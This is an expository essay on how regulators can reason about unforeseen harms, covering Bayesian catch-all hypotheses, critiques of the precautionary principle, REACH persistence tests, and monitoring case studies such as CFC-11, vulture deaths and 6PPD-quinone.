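A Bayesian can add a *catch-all hypothesis*, "something not on our list", and give it a probability of, say, 10%, so that the probabilities of the listed hypotheses add up to less than one. But this causes a problem when new evidence arrives. To revise her beliefs, a Bayesian multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by its *likelihood*, the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and then rescales the results to add up to one.

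In this invented example, fish are dying downstream of a factory, and an inspector finds that they have skin lesions. The last two columns show what she should believe under two guesses about how often "something else" would cause lesions.

| Cause | Belief before | Chance of lesions | Belief after, if "something else" causes lesions 1% of the time | Belief after, if it causes them 50% of the time |
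|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent leak | 60% | 5% | 88% | 36% |
| Low oxygen | 30% | 1% | 9% | 4% |
| Something else | 10% | Unknown | 3% | 60% |

Nobody can say which guess is better, because "something else" includes viruses, pesticides and causes that no one has imagined. But on either guess, a leak is now ten times as likely as low oxygen. So the inspector can compare the causes on her list, but can't say how probable any of them is. That may be enough for a court deciding between two known suspects, but not for a regulator who wants to know whether a product is safe, because safety also depends on effects that aren't on the list.

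Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a complete catch-all makes sense. To understand "every other way the world might be", a person would need some grasp of all the possibilities, including those she can't describe. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that the case against catch-alls fails and that ordinary Bayesianism handles new ideas well. On this view, people who become aware of a new possibility learn to distinguish things they had lumped together. A chemist in 1950 who allowed that CFCs might have "some other effect" would already have included ozone depletion, without being able to pick it out.

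De Canson's view fits how people often think. Steele and Stefánsson themselves mention someone who drives to work in case of "some unusual road incident", without imagining a particular one. But even if the inspector understands "something else", she still doesn't know how often it causes lesions.

### How often does something new turn up?

The probability of the catch-all can be estimated from data. Alan Turing found a way to do this while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953. Suppose a safety agency has recorded 200 findings of harm from one class of products, and 12 kinds of harm appear only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next finding will be a new kind of harm is 12/200, or 6%.

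This is because a finding picked at random from the 200 has a 12 in 200 chance of being the only one of its kind, and so of being new relative to the other 199. If the next finding comes from the same source, its chance of being new should be about the same.

That condition often fails in regulation. A new type of chemical may produce surprises at a different rate from the old ones, and inspectors tend to search where they have found harm before. The method also depends on knowing what sort of thing to record. Steele and Stefánsson discuss the statistician Sandy Zabell's work on a related problem, in which a biologist may catch an unknown species. The biologist can't name the species in advance but knows that it will be a species. An agency that recorded only the illnesses of women who took DES would have missed the cancers in their daughters, however carefully it applied the formula.

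Most importantly, the estimate gives only the frequency of new kinds of harm, not their severity. If a new kind costs €1 million, a 6% chance adds €60,000 to the expected cost of the next finding. If one new kind in 1,000 instead costs €100 billion, that rare case alone adds €6 million, a hundred times as much. Yet a set of 12 kinds would have only about a 1% chance of including such a case, so the agency's records would probably contain no sign of it.

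### After the discovery

When someone thinks of a new possibility, they have to lower the probabilities of the old ones to accommodate it. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for doing this, called *reverse Bayesianism*. Suppose the conservationist gives a probability of 0.6 to the moth eating the cactus and 0.4 to its dying out, and then realises that it might eat native plants instead. The rule requires her first two probabilities to stay in the ratio 3:2, so they fall to 0.54 and 0.36 if she gives the new outcome 0.1, and to 0.3 and 0.2 if she gives it 0.5.

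The name comes from ordinary Bayesian learning, in which a person who rules out an outcome scales up the probabilities of the others and keeps their ratios. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, a person who adds a new outcome scales the others down and keeps their ratios. But while an outcome that is ruled out gets a probability of zero, the rule doesn't determine how much a new outcome should get. The conservationist could choose 0.1 or 0.5 and follow the rule either way.

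Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the ratio should sometimes change. They imagine a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she was working late. He concludes that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning his surprise party, a possibility he had not considered. He reasonably raises the probability that they are just good friends relative to the probability that they are having an affair.

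Similarly, a scientist in 1985 might have thought chlorine and ozone-poor air rising from below were equally likely to have caused the ozone hole. The next year, Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed cloud reactions that could explain how chlorine did the damage, and the scientist would then have been right to favour chlorine.

A defender of reverse Bayesianism might say that the scientist first noticed the new possibility and then learned something from it, and that the rule applies only to the first step. Steele and Stefánsson find this division artificial. They conclude that ratios stay fixed only when the new possibility has no bearing on the comparison, and that there is no general rule for how beliefs should change after a surprise. The dispute matters little to a regulator, because the ratio has changed by the end in either case.

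### Expecting to be surprised

Steele and Stefánsson are more hopeful about people who know in advance that they may have missed something. They use a more modest catch-all for these people, which stands only for the sort of thing a person suspects she has left out and might be able to describe later. Their main example is solar geoengineering, in which aircraft or balloons would put reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Nobody has tried this at anything near the scale needed.

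A minister might think that geoengineering would do more good than harm in every case she can list, and still refuse it. Suppose the listed cases bring an average benefit of 100 units, she reserves a 10% probability for unlisted ones, and doing nothing is worth zero. The expected value of geoengineering is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × *x*, where *x* is the average value of the unlisted cases. This is negative if *x* is below −900, so her refusal is consistent if she expects the unlisted cases to be, on average, more than nine times as bad as the listed ones are good.

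So a person can maximise expected value and still be cautious about ignorance, which answers critics who call such caution irrational. But the minister has to supply both the 10% and the −900. Steele and Stefánsson suggest she look to past experience, because surprises are more likely when an action is new or a situation is complex. Past surprises are a better guide to the 10% than to the −900, for the same reason that the Good–Turing estimate leaves out severity.

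Steele and Stefánsson also defend a principle called Awareness Reflection, which says that a person's belief today should equal the average of the beliefs she expects to hold once she has become aware of more. Suppose a regulator is 90% confident that a dose is safe, but thinks discoveries over the next ten years are equally likely to leave her 90% or 50% confident. The average is 70%, so she should be only 70% confident now.

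Bayesian theory gives precaution some support. Regulators who expect the next discovery to show harm at a still lower dose, as has often happened, should lower their confidence in the current limit now, before they learn what the discovery is. They may also have reason to prefer reversible decisions.

The principle applies only if the regulator can say how her confidence might change and expects to remain the same kind of reasoner. Steele and Stefánsson exclude discoveries that would transform a person's values, as they think planetary geoengineering might. They returned to such choices in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (2022). They also concede that their principles may be less distinctive than they seem, since a careful person would form her present beliefs by thinking about what she might later learn.

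Much of the Bayesian argument about uncertainty in Stirling's strict sense is right. An official who declines to name a probability still acts as if it lay above or below some threshold, and she rarely gains by ignoring weak evidence. But Bayesians have not shown that she needs one exact probability, so Stirling's advice to use intervals and sensitivity tests still holds.

Defenders of probability theory have a weaker case on ignorance. Two officials assessing CFCs in 1950 could have reached opposite decisions. One might give no probability to harms not on their list and approve the gases. The other might give such harms a 10% probability, expect them to be severe, and refuse. Both would be consistent, and neither would be open to a Dutch book. The second official could use probability theory to work out what follows from her 10%, but she would have to get that figure from experience with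 other technologies, and it would not have led her to examine the ozone layer.

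## If ignorance is everywhere, how can it guide a particular decision?

An allowance for ignorance can't change a decision if it is the same for every option, including doing nothing. If an official had refused CFCs in 1950 because they might have unlisted effects, people would still have needed to keep their food cold, and the alternatives could have had unlisted effects too. Earlier refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. Suppose the official scored CFCs at 80 and ammonia at 60 on their known effects, then took 30 points off each for unknown harm. CFCs would still score 20 points higher.

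Some supporters of precaution accept part of this objection. Rippe and Willemsen (2018), in *The Idea of Precaution*, say that anyone whose actions raise fears of serious environmental damage should show that the damage is extremely improbable or scientifically absurd. But they hold that nobody has a moral duty to take precautions against a harm that no one has yet observed or thought possible.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

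The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known version of the objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He considers a strong principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this principle gives no guidance, because regulation creates possible risks too. Slow drug approval protects patients from bad medicines but delays their access to good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal.

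In Sunstein's example of arsenic in American drinking water, cutting the legal limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives. But some economists think expensive regulation causes deaths by making people poorer. One estimate is a death for every $7.25 million spent, or about 28 deaths a year from the arsenic rule. Another is a death for every $15 million, or about 13 a year. High costs could also force local water companies to close, leading households to dig wells with even more arsenic. Sunstein doesn't vouch for these figures. He only needs to show that the harms are possible, because the strong principle rejects any option that carries a possible risk, including both the new limit and the old one.

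The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* replies that few people defend a principle that strong. Most versions apply only to serious harms, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Sunstein himself calls weaker versions sensible, including much of the European Commission's. His argument still shows that a regulator has to examine the substitute as well as the product. However, the harms in his examples have all been identified, so officials can at least try to compare them. That is much harder when nobody has identified the harm.

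### Peterson's contradiction

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precaution, stated as an exact rule for choosing, contradicts other principles that reasonable people hold. Under his simpler version of the rule, people must choose whichever option is less likely to end in catastrophe, and treat two options as equally good if catastrophe is equally likely under both. Suppose two pesticides each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but one usually brings a good harvest and the other a poor one. Under the rule they are equally good, although the first is plainly better. A defender can repair this by using the harvest to break the tie.

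Peterson's more careful version has no rule about ties and excludes an option only if catastrophe is sufficiently more likely than under the alternative and the chances aren't negligible. Suppose a new energy system would raise the chance of a catastrophe this century from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, but bring electricity to a billion people. If that increase is large enough to trigger the rule, the rule excludes the system despite its benefits. So the rule contradicts the belief that a big enough benefit can sometimes justify a somewhat higher chance of catastrophe.

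Boyer‐Kassem (2017) defended the principle in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, partly on the grounds that Peterson had assumed people can compare the value of any two outcomes. Stewart (2025) showed in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that the contradiction remains without that assumption, because a single acceptable trade of the kind just described is enough to produce it. Stefánsson (2018) also proved in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that precaution is difficult to reconcile with any trade between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

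These proofs are a good reason to reject an absolute ban on such trades, but they don't rule out other kinds of caution. Stewart suggests first weighing benefits against risks, by keeping every option that comes out best on at least one reasonable set of probabilities and values, and then using a cautious rule to choose among them.

Stewart also doubts that precaution has any interesting use unless people can specify the outcomes at least roughly. "Some serious harm that nobody has listed" is an extremely rough specification. An official who uses it needs some way to judge whether such a harm is more likely, or would be worse, under one option than another.

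### What Gardiner and Steel add

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes on climate change, answered the charge of incoherence by limiting when precaution applies. He would use maximin, the rule of guarding against the worst outcome, only when four conditions hold: knowledge of the probabilities is absent or very insecure; the decision-makers care little for gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees; the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes; and those outcomes are realistic. His everyday example is buying insurance.

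Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that these conditions make the decision so easy that many other rules would give the same answer. The conditions give little help with real policies, which usually involve hard trade-offs. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also denies that Gardiner's rule captures the standard cases, and finds that the varied habits of navigators match them better. Gardiner's last condition is also hard to apply under ignorance, because nobody can call an outcome realistic before thinking of it.

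Steel's own answer is more useful. He requires *consistency*: the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. His second criterion, *efficiency*, favors the cheapest of the consistent precautions. Suppose a government bans nuclear power under the rule "avoid energy sources that may do irreversible harm". If coal will replace nuclear power, the same rule counts against the ban, because coal's carbon dioxide may irreversibly harm the climate. The ban is consistent if wind and solar power can replace nuclear power without comparable harm.

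The same test works for unlisted harms if officials apply it to properties they can observe. An official who is suspicious of CFCs because they are new and last for decades must ask whether the same is true of ammonia. It isn't new, and it leaves the air within days. This gives her a reason to deduct more points from CFCs than from ammonia, so the allowances no longer cancel out.

### Signs that a surprise is likelier or would cost more

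In *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, David Gee describes each product as having a "knowledge-to-ignorance ratio". He says nobody can calculate it, but thinks people can see that it is much higher for asbestos than for nanotechnology. He lists features that may justify precaution, several of which officials can check before anyone has identified a harm. The scale and speed of a product's use also belong among these checkable features.

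| Sign | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Novelty | People have had little time to notice any harm |
| Geographic spread | The product meets species and conditions that nobody tested |
| Scale of use | A harmful effect reaches more people or places |
| Speed of rollout | Use grows before slow effects appear |
| Persistence | The product remains after people stop using it |
| Bioaccumulation | Animals build up far higher concentrations than their surroundings |
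| Irreversibility | Nobody can undo the damage |

Novelty and spread mainly make a surprise more likely, while most of the other signs mainly make it more harmful. Persistence does this by letting a substance build up and remain after releases stop. Suppose a factory releases 1,000 tonnes of a chemical every year. If half of it breaks down every 40 days, the amount in the environment levels off at about 160 tonnes, and less than 1% of that is left a year after releases stop. If the chemical lasts as long as CFC-12, the amount eventually approaches 100,000 tonnes, and 99% is still there a year after releases stop. Speed has a similar effect. If a harm takes ten years to appear and use doubles every two years, use will have grown 32-fold by the time anyone sees the harm.

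Officials can also ask how hard anyone has looked for harm. Gee reports that over two decades the European Union spent €28.5 billion on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, but only about 3% of it on studying possible hazards. The absence of known harms is weaker evidence of safety when researchers have done so little to look for them.

### How persistence became a legal test

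Swedish law was an early model, with a 1973 act that let regulators take action against a chemical on a "scientific suspicion of risk" and required manufacturers to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt. According to the European Environment Agency, Swedish policy later came to use persistence and bioaccumulation as "proxies" for effects that were possible but unknown.

The European Union built the same idea into REACH, its main chemicals law, in 2006. REACH defines persistence by half-life, the time it takes half of a substance to break down. A substance counts as persistent if its half-life exceeds the threshold for any one of the settings the law lists.

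| Setting | Persistent | Very persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Sea water | 60 days | 60 days |
| Fresh or estuary water | 40 days | 60 days |
| Marine sediment | 180 days | 180 days |
| Fresh or estuary sediment | 120 days | 180 days |
| Soil | 120 days | 180 days |

Under REACH, regulators assess bioaccumulation by comparing a substance's concentration in aquatic animals, usually fish, with its concentration in the surrounding water. A substance is bioaccumulative if the ratio is above 2,000 and very bioaccumulative if it is above 5,000. If a substance meets only the lower thresholds, regulators must also show that it is toxic. If it is both very persistent and very bioaccumulative, they can class it as a substance of very high concern without showing any harm, and may then require companies to seek permission to use it. A court can apply this form of precaution against ignorance because a laboratory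 can measure a half-life without knowing what the chemical might do.

The largest current test of the approach concerns PFAS, a family of thousands of fluorine compounds used in waterproof clothing, non-stick pans, refrigerants and chip-making. PFAS, or the substances they break down into, can last for decades or longer. Some PFAS, such as PFOA, have well-documented health effects, but scientists have barely studied most of them. In January 2023 Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed restricting more than 10,000 PFAS as a group, largely because they persist. The proposal included temporary exemptions for uses that lack alternatives.

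The European Chemicals Agency received over 5,600 comments on the proposal. A revised version from August 2025 raises the option of letting some industries continue under emission controls. The agency planned for its two scientific committees to finish their opinions by the end of 2026. The European Commission must then draft a restriction for member states to vote on. In late 2026 the general restriction is therefore still not law, although narrower rules cover particular PFAS and uses. Sunstein's point about substitutes also applies here, because the proposal includes many of the refrigerant gases that replaced CFCs.

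### Would the signs have caught the old surprises?

The European Environment Agency thinks the general signs would have identified some hazards. It points out that CFCs, PCBs and MTBE were all new artificial chemicals that persisted and spread easily, so people could have worked out from the start that any problem would take years to go away. But the legal test is narrower than the general signs, and the two give different results.

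| Case | General signs at the start | EU test for very persistent, very bioaccumulative substances |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | New, inert, able to spread through the air | Misses them: it has no threshold for air, and CFCs hardly build up in animals |
| PCBs | New, durable, able to spread widely | Catches many of them |
| DES | New, but the body clears it quickly | Misses it: the rules largely exempt medicines |
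| BSE | An old practice and an agent that nobody had identified | Misses it: there was no chemical to test |

If officials had noticed the warning signs, they could have restricted CFCs rather than banned them, since the gases that CFCs replaced were poisonous. They could have allowed CFCs in sealed refrigerators, required repairers to recover the gas, and kept it out of spray cans. Those measures would have prevented a large share of later releases, even if no one had foreseen the ozone hole.

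The list was drawn from industrial chemicals and leaves out a sign that mattered for DES. The drug did not persist, but it had lasting effects because it acted on organs while they were forming, so a list for medicines would need to include exposure in the womb. BSE is a harder case because the relevant sign is easy to add once we know what happened. Feeding cattle to cattle gave an infection a way to circulate and multiply, and an official who looked for such loops might have worried about it.

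Testing the signs on famous disasters also can't show how many harmless products they would flag. Durability is often the reason people want a material, so treating it as a warning sign may flag many harmless ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 10,000 chemicals will cause a serious surprise, and that the signs flag 60 of those and 990 of the harmless ones. A flagged chemical then has a 6% chance of causing a surprise, against 0.4% for an unflagged one. This difference is a good reason to test flagged chemicals first and limit their release. But 94% of them are harmless, so a ban on all of them would be hard to defend unless substitutes were cheap or the rare surprise was very bad.

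### How much evidence is enough?

In *On Different Types of Uncertainties in the Context of the Precautionary Principle* (2011), the Norwegian risk analyst Terje Aven proposes another way to decide when precaution applies. He argues that an uncertain threat isn't enough, since almost every threat is uncertain. He would apply precaution when scientists don't understand the causes well enough to have an accurate model for predicting an activity's consequences.

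This makes ignorance usable as a trigger. No one can answer whether this gas has effects we haven't thought of, but in 1950 it was clear that no one could predict where it would go after it leaked. Aven's test would also have picked out BSE in 1986, when officials had no reliable way to predict whether it would infect people. The test works less well when experts are confident in a bad model. The scientists who expected Cumbrian sheep to be clean in three weeks would have said they understood the causes.

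Once officials have some evidence of a particular harm, they have to decide how much evidence they need before acting. Gee sets out five levels of strength of evidence, with rough percentages.

| Strength of evidence | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 90–99% | Most criminal convictions |
| Strong | 65–90% | "Reasonably certain", in a US food law of 1996 |
| Moderate | 33–65% | "Reasonable grounds for concern", in the European Commission's 2000 communication |
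| Weak | 10–33% | "Scientific suspicion of risk", in the Swedish act of 1973 |
| Very weak | 1–10% | Household fire insurance |

The right level of evidence depends on the consequences of a mistake, as in the break-even sum for the insecticide. A precaution that costs 1% of the damage it would prevent is worth taking if the chance of that damage is above 1%. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill made the same point without numbers in 1965. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, but wanted very strong evidence before making people give up smoking or a fuel they liked. Sunstein similarly recommends research when evidence is weak, public disclosure when it is stronger, and controls when it is stronger still.

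These levels all measure evidence for a harm that someone has already identified. Gee even writes that every responsible use of the principle needs some plausible evidence linking exposure to harm, which is hard to reconcile with his own table, where precaution also covers unknown impacts. The REACH thresholds suggest a way to do so. Regulators can require strong evidence that a substance persists and accumulates without requiring evidence that it is harmful. That evidence establishes how serious an unexpected harm would probably be, without identifying the harm.

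### Does humility change decisions?

Both of the European Environment Agency's volumes call for humility about science. Humility can be a procedure in which advisers state what they have and have not studied, but it is of little use to an official as just an attitude. In 1950, an adviser on CFCs could have reported that tests had covered whether the gas was poisonous or flammable, but not where it went when it escaped. A minister might then have asked why that had not been studied.

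In 2003 Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, proposed a fuller procedure called "technologies of humility". She wanted governments to ask how experts have framed a problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and who loses, and how society will learn from the results. Asking who gains helps governments judge how much ignorance is worth accepting. If a product's benefits are trivial, as with a CFC spray can, even a small allowance for unidentified harm can outweigh them.

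There is little evidence that admitting ignorance changes what governments do, and some cases are discouraging. In 1969 Britain's Swann Committee anticipated many of the later problems with antibiotics in animal feed. According to the Agency, overconfident scientists later prevailed, and researchers did not follow up the committee's concerns about resistance until the 1990s. Southwood's committee on BSE thought the disease was most unlikely to endanger people, but its 1989 report warned that the implications would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers and officials later cited the report as proof that beef was safe.

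Gee counts only five precautionary actions among the 34 case studies in the two volumes. Most of them, such as France's 1999 ban on the pesticide Gaucho, responded to a harm that people already suspected. European rules on genetically modified crops come closer to responding to ignorance, because governments singled out a new technology before anyone had shown that it did damage. This evidence doesn't show whether humbler advice would have led to better decisions, but it does suggest that a warning in a report is easy to ignore unless it obliges someone to act, as the REACH thresholds do.

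## Can monitoring find hazards that nobody has thought of?

A regulator can use half-lives to decide which chemicals to monitor, but can't tell from a half-life what harm a chemical might do. The people who design a monitoring programme still have to choose which animals to count, which tissues to sample and which gases to measure before anyone knows which will matter.

Researchers tend to study what they already know. In the European Environment Agency's *Implications for science and governance*, part of its 2013 volume, the environmental health researcher Philippe Grandjean reports a count of how often chemicals were mentioned in 78 environmental and toxicology journals from 2000 to 2009. Lead had 8,926 mentions. Thirteen mass-produced chemicals that the US Environmental Protection Agency considered most in need of study had 352 in total, and five of them had none. Grandjean, who has published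 many papers on lead and mercury, thinks convenience explains much of this, because laboratories already own instruments that measure metals cheaply, and a young researcher who spends years developing a method for an unfamiliar compound will publish less.

### Four ways of looking

Scientists use *targeted monitoring* to answer a question set in advance, such as how hunting affects duck numbers. *Surveillance monitoring* records many things over a long period in case one of them changes. The North American Breeding Bird Survey, for example, covers hundreds of species, whether or not anyone is worried about them. Scientists can also put off deciding some of what to look for, either by freezing samples for later analysis or by screening them without a preset list of chemicals.

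| Method | What people must choose first | What stays open | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted monitoring | The question and the measurement | The answer | Misses most things outside the question |
| Long general record | What to count, and where | The cause of any change | Seldom identifies the cause |
| Stored samples | What to collect and keep | What to measure in it | Some substances decay, and someone must think of looking |
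| Open chemical screening | The sample and the instrument | Which chemicals turn up | Finds chemicals, not harm |

In 1999, Swedish chemists showed the value of stored samples. They analysed breast milk collected in Stockholm since 1972 for PBDEs, a family of flame retardants that nobody was looking for when the collection began. Between 1972 and 1997, the concentration rose more than fiftyfold, from 0.07 to 4 nanograms per gram of fat. Fresh milk alone would have given them one low reading, which could not have shown that the concentration was rising.

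For open screening, chemists use a mass spectrometer that measures the mass of molecules precisely enough to let them often work out a compound's formula, even if no catalogue lists it. A single water sample can produce thousands of signals, most of them unidentified, so chemists need some other reason to choose which one to investigate.

### The gas that should have been disappearing

Governments agreed under the Montreal Protocol to end production of CFC-11 by 2010, and reported production was close to zero from 2006. Old insulating foam was still leaking the gas, but scientists expected the leaks to shrink and the concentration in the air to fall faster. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline had slowed. The concentration measured at remote stations fell by a steady 2.1 parts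 per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

Ultraviolet light destroys CFC-11 at a roughly known rate, so a slower fall in its concentration suggests that more is escaping. Montzka's team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, from 54,000 to 67,000. They acknowledged that changes in stratospheric circulation might account for up to half of that increase. But the difference between northern and southern concentrations had also widened by half, and their models did not reproduce this with constant emissions. In autumn samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall together with industrial gases from eastern Asia. The team concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

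Stations in South Korea and Japan then helped locate the source. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that eastern China's annual emissions had grown by about 7,000 tonnes, which was 40 to 60% of the global increase. Nature Asia places most of the growth around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China stepped up inspections, and in 2019 global emissions fell by 26% to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) found that eastern China's emissions had also returned to their earlier level.

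This was a real surprise, but it was easy to detect because the network already measured CFC-11 and scientists had a forecast to compare with the readings. They could not have noticed a gas that no one was measuring. Even with these measurements and a forecast, they took more than five years to publish the finding and never located the source of much of the remaining increase. The Conversation (2019) called for more stations to detect regional emissions. According to IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations, regions without monitoring came up again at the Protocol's 37th meeting in 2025, when governments discussed gaps between measured and reported emissions of hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that replaced many CFCs.

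### Dead vultures and dying salmon

Between 1991 and 1993, Indian ornithologists counted birds of prey along roads across northern India. When they repeated the counts in 2000, white-rumped vultures, once among the most common large birds of prey in the world, had declined by more than 90%. By 2007 the decline had reached 99.9%. The counts did not show the cause, and many scientists suspected an infectious disease.

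A team in Pakistan led by the American veterinary pathologist Lindsay Oaks examined dead vultures and found that most had died of kidney failure. Tests for infections, pesticides and metals did not reveal the cause. Since the vultures lived mainly on dead livestock, the team asked vets and drug sellers which medicines farmers were giving their animals, and identified diclofenac, a cheap painkiller also commonly used by people. They found it in all 25 vultures that had died of kidney failure and in none of 13 that had died of other causes. Vultures that ate meat from treated animals also died of kidney failure. The team published these results in 2004, and India, Pakistan and Nepal moved to ban the veterinary drug in 2006.

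Later modelling suggested that lethal residues in only about 1 in 130 to 1 in 760 carcasses were enough to cause the decline. If a vulture feeds every three days and 1 carcass in 500 is lethal, its chance of dying from the drug within a year is 1 − 0.998¹²⁰, or about 21%. Vultures raise at most one chick a year, so they cannot replace losses on that scale. An inspector testing livestock carcasses for drugs might well have dismissed residues in 0.2% of them as unimportant. The economists Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan estimated in 2024 that the loss of the vultures led to about 500,000 additional human deaths in India between 2000 and 2005, as carcasses rotted and feral dogs multiplied.

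In the second case, coho salmon returning to streams around Seattle were dying before they could spawn. In some streams 40 to 90% died, usually after rain. Researchers suspected road runoff, and found that water in which they had soaked tyre particles killed coho within hours. That water contained more than 2,000 chemical signals. Zhenyu Tian and colleagues separated it into fractions, tested each on young coho, discarded the harmless ones and repeated the process until they had isolated one lethal compound.

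In 2020 Tian's team identified the chemical in road runoff that was killing coho salmon as 6PPD-quinone. Manufacturers add 6PPD to tyres because it reacts with ozone before the ozone can crack the rubber, and 6PPD-quinone is a product of that reaction. They had used 6PPD for decades, but nobody had been looking for what it turned into. The team re-examined stored extracts of runoff and creek water from the American west coast and found the compound at lethal concentrations. Chum salmon, a close relative of coho, survive in the same runoff, so a safety test on chum would have found no problem.

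In both cases people saw animals dying and then searched for the chemical. This suggests that recording things many different hazards would disturb could partly solve the problem of choosing what to measure. A virus, a pesticide or a drug could reduce the number of vultures, and the people counting them did not have to guess which it would be. But while people notice when large birds vanish or salmon die in a city creek, they would probably miss a similar collapse among soil mites unless someone had already decided to count them.

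### How much effort should go to unknown unknowns?

In 2006 the American wildlife scientists James Nichols and Byron Williams argued against designing monitoring programmes solely to catch unexpected problems. They pointed out that conservationists already can't afford to address every problem they know about, and that no programme can be relied on to detect unexpected ones. Wintle, Runge and Bekessy (2010) addressed the dispute mathematically in *Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns*.

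A manager divides a budget between targeted monitoring (programme 1) and surveillance (programme 2). Each has a probability *q* of helping to solve a known problem, which is worth *R*, and a probability *p* of detecting an unforeseen disaster if one is developing. Such disasters occur with probability *f* and cost *C* if neither programme detects them. The expected benefit is

V = R × [1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)] − f × C × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

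The first bracket is the chance that at least one programme solves the known problem. The second part is the expected loss from a disaster that both programmes miss. Wintle and colleagues assume that spending more never makes a programme worse, and that targeted monitoring is at least as good as surveillance at solving the known problem. They also assume that a disaster, once detected, costs nothing. Spending everything on surveillance then beats spending everything on targeted monitoring only if

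p₂ − p₁ > (R / fC) × (q₁ − q₂)

Surveillance can make up for its weakness at detecting known hazards only if it is better at detecting unexpected ones and those unexpected hazards are serious enough.

Their example is a threatened insect with about 200 colonies. Solving the known problem adds 10 colonies, and an unforeseen disaster has a 1% chance of destroying 100. The gain from solving the known problem is therefore 10 times the expected loss from the disaster (R/fC = 10). With a budget of $100,000, targeted monitoring has an 80% chance of solving the known problem and surveillance about 30%. To make up for that 50-point gap, surveillance would have to be 500 percentage points better at catching surprises, which is impossible. Spending everything on targeted monitoring gains 7 colonies on average, against about 2 for surveillance. The best choice is to split the budget, with 57% for targeted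 monitoring and 43% for surveillance. If the total budget is below about $70,000, the best choice is to spend it all on targeted monitoring.

The 43% is weak support for searching for unknown unknowns, because they account for very little of it. Even with the whole budget, surveillance in this example catches only about 5% of unforeseen disasters. The expected loss from disasters is one colony (1% of 100), so catching 5% of them saves 0.05 colonies. Surveillance is worth much more as a second attempt at the known problem, where it can raise the chance of success from 80% to as much as 86% and so add 0.6 colonies. That gain depends on the two programmes succeeding or failing independently.

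The conclusion changes if the possible disaster is large enough. Suppose that solving the known problem is worth €10 million and that an unforeseen disaster, again with a probability of 1%, would cost €100 billion. R/fC is then 0.01, and surveillance needs to be only half a percentage point better at catching surprises. Wintle and colleagues think managers could estimate *f* to within a factor of ten from past emergencies, and might estimate *C* the same way. But such records share the weakness of the Good–Turing estimate, because they will probably contain none of the rare, enormous surprises.

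Assuming that detection prevents the loss also overstates the value of monitoring. British officials detected BSE in 1986 but kept allowing sick cattle into the food supply. If governments act in time on only half of the hazards monitoring detects, its value in averting disasters falls by half.

Surveillance is also not clearly better than targeted research at making discoveries. In several of Wintle and colleagues' examples, it confirmed what people already suspected. Property owners in the eastern United States noticed that bats were dying, and existing bat counts then showed how fast the disease was spreading. In Tasmania, roadside wildlife counts begun in 1975 helped researchers show, without waiting for a new study, that a facial cancer was wiping out Tasmanian devils. Targeted research can also produce surprises. Scientists who had felled trees in New Hampshire to study the effect on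 nutrients later used their data to link sulphur emissions to acid rain.

### What an empty result rules out

Suppose that 1,000 people use a product and none of them develops a certain illness. As with the healthy calves of cows with BSE, this is good evidence against a high rate. Here that means a rate above about 0.3%, because at 0.3% the chance of seeing no cases would be only 5% (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). But a rate of 0.3% would still mean 30,000 cases among 10 million users. Under what statisticians call the *rule of three*, seeing no cases among *n* people is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/*n*. The same rule can be used to work out how many people a study needs. For a 95% chance of seeing even one case of the DES cancer, researchers would have had to follow at least 3,000 exposed daughters.

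The task is much harder if the illness also has other causes. Suppose that 1% of people get an illness anyway and a chemical raises this to 1.2%. A study of 1,000 exposed and 1,000 unexposed people would typically find about 12 cases in the first group and 10 in the second, a difference that chance easily produces. The study's *statistical power*, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, is only about 7% here. Reaching 80% would take roughly 43,000 people in each group. Yet if a hundred million people are exposed, the chemical causes 200,000 extra cases.

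Wildlife counts have the same weakness. Grandjean cites a 2007 study of how well existing surveys could detect a precipitous decline in marine mammals, defined as the loss of half the population within 15 years. The surveys would have missed 72 to 90% of such declines in various whales and 55% in polar bears, because the counts were too infrequent or imprecise to reach statistical significance. Grandjean recommends that researchers report how large an effect they could have overlooked. Officials would then be less likely to be reassured by a finding of "no significant decline" when the population may have halved.

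Nobody can calculate in advance the statistical power of monitoring to detect an unknown hazard, because the calculation requires a particular effect. Supporters of surveillance therefore can't prove its worth in the usual way, nor can critics prove that it is worthless.

### Harm that appears decades later

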